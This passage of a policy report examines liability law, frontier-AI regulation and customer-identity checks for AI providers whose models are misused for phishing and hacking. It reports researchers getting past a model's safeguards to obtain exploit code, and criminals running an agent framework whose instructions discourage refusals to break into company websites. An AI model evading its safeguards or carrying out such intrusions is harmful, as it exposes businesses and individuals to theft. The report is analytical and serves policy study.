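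A company that loses Section 230 protection because the output is its own speech may not be protected by the First Amendment either. In a second note, Crowell & Moring give this warning about features that create new output. They base it on an August 2026 ruling, now under appeal, that a platform's recommendation algorithm was not the platform's own expression. The First Amendment is a weak defence for phishing in any case, since American courts don't protect fraudulent speech.

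### Product liability in Europe

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for the damage even if it took every care. EU governments had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It explicitly counts software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, which settles an old argument about the 1985 directive it replaces. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must take reasonably foreseeable use into account.

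Article 13 addresses the problem that defeats American plaintiffs by not reducing a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a defect in a model and a criminal's act together injured someone, the manufacturer would owe the victim the full amount and could then try to recover a share from the criminal. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can also get a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

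Little of this helps a fraud victim. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Its preamble says that purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability. The building firm can't claim, both because its loss is financial and because only natural persons can claim. The bookkeeper might have a claim if the theft had made her ill, but she would still have to show that a defect in the software, and not just the thief, caused the harm.

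A criminal service usually includes software from more than one company, so it may be unclear who the manufacturer is. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes the manufacturer of the modified version and may be liable for its defects. They rank the ways of adapting a model from writing better prompts, which hardly changes it, up to training a new model on its output. They generally think the original developer shouldn't be responsible for risks that come only from how someone else applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. On this view, Mailroom's developer would be responsible for the email tool he built, but wrapping prompts around the model would not make him its manufacturer.

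The EU had also planned to make ordinary negligence claims easier. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and would sometimes have made courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of purely financial harm are left with national law, which varies widely. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and unlike German and English law, it doesn't treat purely financial loss differently.

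Britain has kept its older law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is unclear about software and doesn't compensate people for purely financial loss. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025, partly because of AI. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires large platforms to take proportionate steps against fraudulent content. Lui and Miglionico point out in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that the Act gives scam victims no direct claim against those platforms, and they want software developers, platforms and financial firms to share the losses.

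In the United States, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The plaintiffs in the xAI case already argue that a chatbot should be treated like any other badly designed product, but with a statute, plaintiffs would not have to persuade each court that software is a product.

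### What the frontier AI laws require

Regulators can order a company to take precautions and fine it if it doesn't, even if nobody has been hurt or no victim can prove her loss. Laws on the most capable models, often called frontier models, do something like this, but they were written for much larger disasters than Mailroom.

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Those providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

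- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers

Ordinary phishing does not fit the last two well. The first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. Signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

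California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules, up to $1 million for each violation.

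New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could in principle examine how a company responds to fraud complaints, but only if the company's framework covers them.

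Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, the theft from the building firm is far from triggering any of this. The definition covers a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, from a single incident. Theft counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, or if the model escaped its developer's control. Microsoft could link about $1.7 million in losses to EvilTokens. The FBI's figure for Outsider was $1.9 billion, but that covered millions of separate stolen cards over three years, and people chose the victims.

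These laws could help a victim indirectly. American courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness, but only when the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm, and a law about catastrophes was not meant to protect one firm from financial loss. A published framework may be more useful. If a company has written that it reviews accounts after a credible report of misuse, and its records show that it ignored one, a plaintiff's lawyer can show both to a jury. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, but under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume a defect when a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered.

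### Consumer protection agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American regulator best placed to deal with ordinary fraud. It can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice, even one that hasn't caused deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A provider that kept serving accounts it had good reason to think were criminal could meet that definition. Advertising safeguards it didn't have would be deceptive.

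In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation. But the FTC can compel answers that a fraud victim would need years of litigation to get, if she got them at all.

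In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state regulators to investigate Speechify, whose software can clone voices, over impersonation scams. The group alleges that Speechify failed to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, not that it wanted the scams to happen. This is similar to a negligence claim, but a regulator wouldn't have to overcome the rules on duty and financial loss that block victims' claims.

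The FTC seems unlikely to accept that theory, judging by its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because one feature could produce any number of detailed fake reviews, and obtained an order banning it from selling such a feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI development. A case against the provider of a general model would probably be harder to make, because a general model is much further from misuse than a feature for writing customer reviews.

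The FTC also has limited power to get victims' money back. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the method the agency had most often used to win refunds. Companies that settle often agree to payments or years of outside audits, but the building firm would have no say in the terms.

State attorneys general have similar powers and have been more aggressive. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). In September he asked a court to stop the company and Altman from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). A private victim could not realistically hope for an order that broad,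 and the state may not get it either.

### Moving the loss by contract

If a court ordered a provider to pay, the provider's contracts would determine who ultimately bore the cost. Contracts for access to AI models typically include a usage policy, an indemnity and a liability cap. The usage policy forbids fraud and other misuse and lets the provider close accounts that break the rules. The indemnity requires the customer to reimburse the provider if a third party sues over what the customer did. The liability cap limits what the provider owes the customer, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months.

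Mailroom's developer pays the provider $400 a month, so a cap of twelve months' fees would limit what he could recover to $4,800, even if the provider's mistake ruined his business. If the building firm won its $50,000 from the provider, the indemnity would let the provider claim the whole sum from him. He keeps $600 a month from Mailroom after paying for the model, so unless he has other income or insurance, he couldn't pay, and the provider would bear the loss. If the firm sued the developer instead, he would face the full $50,000 and could pass on at most $4,800 of it, or nothing if the contract excluded such claims.

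The companies' agreements with each other don't bind the building firm, which never signed them. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The indemnity could benefit the public, since a developer who might have to repay the provider has a reason to vet his customers, but only if he has something to lose.

A usage policy can help or hurt a provider in court. Cox pointed to its contract, which banned illegal copying, and the justices took its warnings and suspensions as evidence that it didn't encourage copying. But a policy that forbids phishing also shows that the provider foresaw phishing, and a plaintiff suing for negligence would quote it. The provider is safest if it has a policy and enforces it, and the same is true of the developer's contract with Mailroom's operator.

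The table sets out what each route could do, with the theft from the building firm as the test.

| Route | Harms it reaches | Who can use it | The building firm's $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Mainly injury and damage to property | Victims | Unlikely, even after a specific warning to the provider |
| Claim for knowingly aiding a fraud | Financial loss as well | Victims | Possible if the provider knew of the fraud; some courts may also require intent |
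| EU Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, private property and private data | Individuals, but not companies | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks and serious incidents | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Nothing, though the provider may face a fine |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Catastrophic risks | State authorities | Nothing |
| FTC and state attorneys general | Unfair or deceptive practices, including those that enable fraud | The agencies | Perhaps a refund through a settlement |
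| Contract terms | Losses passed between provider, developer and operator | The parties to each contract | Nothing directly, but they affect who can afford to pay |

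## What can customer checks achieve, and what do AI companies check now?

To enforce its usage policy, Mailroom's model provider needs some idea of who its customers are and what they are doing. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have required banks to find out both for decades. Since 2021 American officials have tried to extend parts of those rules to companies that rent out computers, and AI companies have begun to make some checks of their own.

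### What banks have to do

Suppose the thief sends the building firm's $50,000 to a money mule, a student paid to pass it on. When the student opened his account, the bank had to identify him. American banks collect a name, date of birth, address and identity number and check them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

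The bank then had to judge how risky he was. A student with a part-time job gets routine treatment, while a business that handles a lot of cash may have to explain where the money comes from. After that, the bank monitors the account with software that compares payments with what such a customer normally does. A student who receives $50,000 and sends it abroad the same afternoon should set off an alert. An employee investigates and, if the activity still seems suspicious, reports it to the government without telling the customer. In the United States, the report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

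Only the monitoring could have caught this mule, because he was a real student who had given his real name.

American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce the rule and few banks complied (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). In 1985 the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, and reporting by other banks rose sharply. The rule covered cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers avoided it by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

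### The record in banking

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow the identification rules. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards call for proof of the owner's identity, because criminals can use an anonymous company to open a bank account and keep their own identity hidden. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents.

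The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful. Mentioning the international rules had no effect, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality made firms less likely to ask for documents. Firms replied less often to senders who seemed to have links to terrorism. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had promoted those rules.

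The researchers stopped short of buying the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. American law also didn't require these firms to check owners at the time, so part of the failure was the lack of a rule. Still, a criminal needs only one careless firm, and if 22 per cent of replies include no request for documents, he can expect to find one after four or five replies.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of perhaps $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, or 0.1 per cent. It puts the compliance cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion. Egan and Heim cite a similar industry estimate of $274 billion worldwide in 2022, though it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products.

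Monitoring takes a lot of work for each useful report. In a survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up 4 per cent of reports from the typical bank that kept track. The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to publicise these figures. The 4 per cent may also understate how many reports were useful, because police can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it.

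The main objection to Pol's estimate is that it leaves out deterrence. It includes the money that authorities seize, but not the crimes people don't commit because the proceeds would be hard to use, or the fees launderers take from criminals who go ahead. Nobody has measured these effects well. Some deterrence seems likely, judging by vDOS, the booter whose customers mostly gave up when PayPal closed its accounts. If, as Pol estimates, the rules cost $300 billion a year and crime brings in $3 trillion, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of all profitable crime to save as much as they cost. This counts a dollar of criminal income as a dollar of harm. The harm is often greater than the criminal's income, especially in violent trades, so the break-even point may be lower.

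The United States has meanwhile relaxed some of its rules on company ownership. In January 2024 FinCEN began requiring companies registered in the country to report who controls them, but in March 2025 it exempted all domestic companies. In November 2026 it proposed making permanent a relief it had already granted, which spares banks from repeating their checks on a company's owners each time the company opens an account, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026).

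### From bank accounts to cloud computing

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers, companies that rent out the powerful machines used for AI. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, watch for changes in use, and report customers who matched a risk profile set by the government. One advantage over controls on selling chips is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip after exporting it.

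The scheme would not have covered Mailroom. It would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had needed that much computing power. They set the threshold high to spare everyone else the paperwork, and acknowledged that smaller models could also help with malicious cyber activity. They were also writing mainly about training models, whereas criminal services run models that others have trained.

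Egan and Heim drew on the history of banking to warn that a customer might evade checks by splitting one large project among several providers, much as depositors split their cash. They wanted providers to share information, though American competition law might limit this. They also noted that providers have difficulty checking what customers say they will do, since cloud companies advertise their privacy and some sell "confidential" computing that they can't look into themselves. They therefore proposed relying on what providers already know from billing, such as how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected.

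The US government's proposed customer checks were aimed more directly at crime. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and in October 2023 President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed the rules in January 2024. They would have required companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report the AI training runs. The department could also have barred providers from serving particular foreigners, or customers in a whole country, if it found a pattern of malicious use.

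The department's reasons fit MaxiDed well. It said that attackers rented servers, abandoned them and quickly found replacements, and that some rented through foreign resellers who might not track who their customers were. Cloud companies told the department they had no standard set of information to collect before opening an account, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted the rule would work, because capable criminals know how to avoid identity checks. Others thought foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The department offered to exempt companies that followed approved practices for preventing abuse, which would have let a provider replace identity checks with good monitoring.

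A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so a rule about foreign customers is hard to apply without checking everyone. The proposal also did little about AI models. Someone who pays for access to a model is buying a finished service, not a server on which to run his own software, so the rule probably wouldn't have covered Mailroom's developer even if he had lived abroad.

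The rule remained a proposal under Biden. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy made in March 2025.

### Renting chips that a customer can't buy

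US policymakers then turned their attention from criminals to China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but from 2009 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position through several official opinions. A Chinese company could therefore rent the chips it was not allowed to buy.

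On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau regulate remote use of controlled chips, require licences and punish violations. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June. Under it, cloud companies could choose to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. On 3 December the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that lawmakers want in the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which does not list the bills.

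The government had already acted under its existing powers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that from 15 January 2026 the government would consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, but only if the exporter showed that it had KYC procedures and safeguards on remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

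A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use for chips. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a large system between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The Bureau is taking comments until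 19 January.

The chip rule requires a seller to learn about its customer's customers. American export law counts wilful blindness as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask who rents the machines. Nobody has put a comparable duty on model providers to ask who is behind a developer such as Mailroom's. The chip rule would need large changes to serve as a model for catching fraud, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters. Few criminal services need hundreds of advanced chips, and EvilTokens rented time on Groq's machines.

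### What AI companies ask for

A person can usually start using a chatbot with an email address and perhaps a phone number. Companies ask for more when a customer wants to use their strongest models or build a product on them.

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking businesses to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models in their own software. Someone at the business had to show a government identity document from a country OpenAI served, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit matters more than the document check because it makes it harder for one person to open dozens of accounts. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for people who do defensive security work. Once they verify their identity or apply through their employer, the model refuses fewer of their requests. They still may not make malware or test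 systems without permission.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers ownership as well as location. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by companies from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China, even if the customer is based elsewhere. This resembles a bank's check on beneficial owners and is based on much the same idea as the November chip rule.

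Google has relied more on monitoring. In 2025 its policy was to keep developers' Gemini prompts and the model's answers for 55 days to look for abuse. Developers who paid also had to set up a billing account, which links a customer to a card or bank account, so Google relies indirectly on some of the bank's own checks.

Many businesses get these models through a cloud company instead of from the developer. In 2025 Amazon's cloud service asked customers to fill in a form describing their plans before they first used Anthropic's models. Microsoft kept OpenAI customers' prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and let only approved customers opt out. A form like Amazon's lets the provider compare a customer's stated plans with later use, as a bank compares payments with the job a customer has described, but at first the provider has to rely on the customer's honesty.

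Mailroom's developer would pass all of these checks. He has a real identity and company, he can truthfully write "marketing software for small businesses" on the form, and he serves some honest shops. The checks would be more useful afterwards, because the police could find him quickly and ask who operated Mailroom.

Companies have reserved their strictest checks for cyber capabilities. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only for vetted partners doing defensive security work. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first thought such a model too dangerous to release. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* puts the vetted group at roughly 200 organisations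 in more than 15 countries, and says that Anthropic planned a wider scheme for verified academic and corporate researchers. Staff can examine each of 200 organisations, but they can't do that for a company's millions of ordinary customers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

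According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all of those it tried could produce the same demonstration. It argued that recalling models over a weakness of this size would halt new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

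On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nineteen days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. American officials tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the weakness seem minor, though the dates and the suspension aren't in doubt.

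The order used nationality as a proxy for danger. A full KYC system would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would not have addressed the problem that prompted the order. The people who found the weakness worked for one of Anthropic's partners and would have passed any identity check. The remedy was better screening of what people asked the model to do.

### Which routes the checks can reach

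Criminal services get their AI from ordinary accounts, stolen or resold accounts, and open-weight models. Identity checks help most with ordinary accounts and least with open-weight models.

| Source of the model | Identity checks | Monitoring of use |
|---|---|---|
| Account opened by the criminal himself | Make it harder to return after a ban and give police a name | Can spot fraud in the requests |
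| Account of a software firm that serves criminals | Identify the firm but not its customers | Can spot patterns, if the firm labels its users separately |
| Stolen account | Lead to the victim of the theft | Can spot a sudden change in use |
| Account opened by one person and sold to another | Lead to the seller | Can spot a change in use, if there was any earlier use |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Fall to the host | The host sees how much computing the customer uses, but seldom the content |
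| Open-weight model on the criminal's own or hijacked computers | None | None |

Identity checks probably work best against casual criminals. Outsider's sellers allegedly taught buyers to make scam sites with Gemini, and a buyer who had to show Google his passport first might well have decided against it. The checks would hinder professionals less. Fox Tempest got hundreds of accounts past the identity checks on Microsoft's signing service, which were stricter than those most AI customers face. In *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a post on its InfoStealers blog, the security company Hudson Rock expects stolen and resold accounts to defeat KYC at AI companies too. Hudson Rock sells protection against stolen passwords, so it gains from that prediction, but the growth of LLMjacking supports the prediction.

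Open-weight models limit what any check by a model provider can do, and the less they lag behind the best closed models, the tighter that limit is. Epoch AI, an independent research group, put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months on 16 October 2026 in *Open-weight models*. The best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of the previous spring. The gap in general ability was about four months in May. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

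GLM-5.2, an earlier version of Z.ai's model, refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The security newsletter Risky Business concludes from advances in open-weight models that nobody can keep offensive-cyber abilities in trusted hands for long (*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

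That conclusion is too strong for the newest capabilities. If the lag for Mythos 5 is also six to seven months, an open-weight model will match it in December 2026 or January 2027. Vetted access would then have given about 200 organisations half a year to find and repair flaws before everyone else had an equally capable tool. Half a year helps a company a lot if it repairs its software promptly, but very little if it takes two years. The conclusion holds much better for fraud, where an open-weight model can usually replace a closed one, so checks on the closed model's customers mostly add inconvenience.

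Hosts will also have fewer chances to check the people who run open-weight models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A criminal who needs only year-old capabilities may therefore not need a host.

### Who a customer is and what he does

Each supplier sees a different part of a customer's conduct. A bank sees who pays whom, but not why. A company that rents out servers sees how much computing a customer uses. A model provider sees the requests themselves, so its monitoring is more informative than a bank's but also more intrusive. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with them. A law firm or hospital might refuse such terms for good reasons.

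Sometimes a provider can't tell whether a request is harmful until it knows who made it. A bank may ask a model to write to its customers about their accounts, but the same message from anybody else would be phishing. A security engineer looking for flaws in her employer's software makes much the same request as an attacker looking for a way in. In these cases, identity checks and monitoring work better together than separately. The schemes for verified defenders combine them by relaxing the limits for people whose work the AI company has confirmed. The company has to check the work as well as the name, because a passport doesn't show whose software its holder has permission to test.

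Mailroom's provider can't make that comparison because it deals with the developer, not the people whose purposes matter. Banks that hold accounts for smaller banks have the same problem, so they ask how the smaller banks check their own customers. The 2024 cloud proposal would have treated foreign resellers the same way. A model provider could likewise require developers to verify their business customers, or to give each one a separate label so that a hundred fraudsters don't look like one email tool. But a developer who earns $1,000 a month from Mailroom has little reason to check its customers carefully, as the company-formation firms showed when customers offered to pay extra.

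Collecting identity documents creates a new risk, because thieves can use stolen documents for further fraud. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into a supplier's system might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. An AI company that held documents for millions of customers would be a far more valuable target. It could reduce the risk by having a specialist firm check each document and keep only the result, though the Discord breach shows that attackers can break into an outside firm's systems.

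Strict checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but good reasons not to show them, such as a dissident who wants help with a leaflet. Banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers because checking them cost more than they brought in. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil had to go to court to keep its account for a time. An AI company facing penalties for its customers' crimes might treat small developers from poor countries in the same way. The people shut out by the government's order in June 2026 included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company knew.

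## Who answers for an agent built from other people's parts?

Customer checks usually don't work for free agent frameworks, because strangers download the software and run it themselves without becoming the developer's customers. An AI agent may also combine parts from several suppliers, each of which can truthfully say that it didn't build the whole agent.

### The parts and who controls them

Suppose the building firm's bookkeeper sets up an agent and tells it to "get our overdue invoices paid". The framework sends her instruction to an AI model, along with a list of the tools the agent may use, such as the firm's email and accounts programs. The model returns a suggested action, perhaps writing to a customer who is two months late. It can't send the email itself, so the framework runs the email program and sends the result back to the model, which suggests the next step. This repeats until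 the model returns a message that the job is finished or somebody stops the agent.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes the same loop and points out that the model only recommends actions. Different people control the other parts. The framework's author decides whether the agent asks permission before it acts, although anyone running a copy can change that. Add-ons are extra tools, often written by other people, who decide what each tool does when the agent uses it. The host can switch off the server. The bookkeeper chooses the goal and the accounts the agent may use. The accounts may matter more, because an agent without the bank password can't make a payment.

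### Three ways to supply an agent

How much anyone else can see or stop depends on how the agent reaches its user.

| Form | Who has a customer | Who keeps records | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free framework that the user runs alone | The model provider and the host, if the user rents from them | The user; the model provider may keep the requests | The user; the provider or host, by closing an account |
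| Framework with a marketplace of add-ons | The same companies; the marketplace has accounts for add-on authors | The same, plus the marketplace's list of uploads | The same; the marketplace can withdraw an add-on |
| Hosted agent sold by subscription | The company that runs it | That company | That company, immediately |

If the bookkeeper ran a free framework and an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else would know that the agent existed. A marketplace's operator knows a little more, because people need an account to publish an add-on. The operator can remove a harmful add-on from the catalogue, but copies already installed may keep working, and the operator doesn't see what agents do with them.

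The company that runs a hosted agent can see the instructions, the agent's actions and the subscriber's payment details, much as a booter's operator can. If it rents the model from another company, that company sees only one large customer, as Mailroom's model provider does.

### Cairn

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story, describes how criminals used Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen Cairn control panels that criminals had accidentally left open to the internet. The most active user, who wrote in Chinese, had been working through online shops since 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The user appeared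 to rely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Fagerland estimated that the model access cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. EvilTokens charged its customers $1,500 just to join. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that the Cairn figures are rough because the panels showed no usage totals to check them against.

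*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a second group, which was investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group was probably one person or a small team. In August and September it ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got access or data at ten of them, including a US teachers' union with more than a million member records. It used its own modified copy of Cairn on a server in Hong Kong. This copy had an add-on that the public version lacks and worked with models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The researchers concluded with moderate confidence that the group was gathering intelligence and had links to China.

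Mailroom needed an operator because its customers couldn't build the service themselves. Cairn's users got the framework free, rented a model and chose their own victims, so nobody rented them a criminal capability. A Cairn user who picks victims is as guilty as Mailroom's customer and may be just as hard for the law to reach, especially if he works for a government.

Cairn's author, known online as le1xia0, wrote on X that the platform was "not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use "is not my intention". *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) offers some support, reporting that many of the exposed panels seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. But Zorz calls Cairn a framework for that kind of testing, and its built-in instructions leave the model little room to decline a task. A court considering the author's intent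 would want to know the reason for those instructions and what he knew about the people using Cairn. Someone who gives software away to strangers usually knows very little about them.

### An author with no customers

The developer of a free framework can't easily do any of the things that know-your-customer rules require of a bank. People can download the software without giving a name, and it runs on machines the developer never sees. The developer could demand a passport before each download, but a free licence lets anyone pass on copies, so one verified person could supply everyone else.

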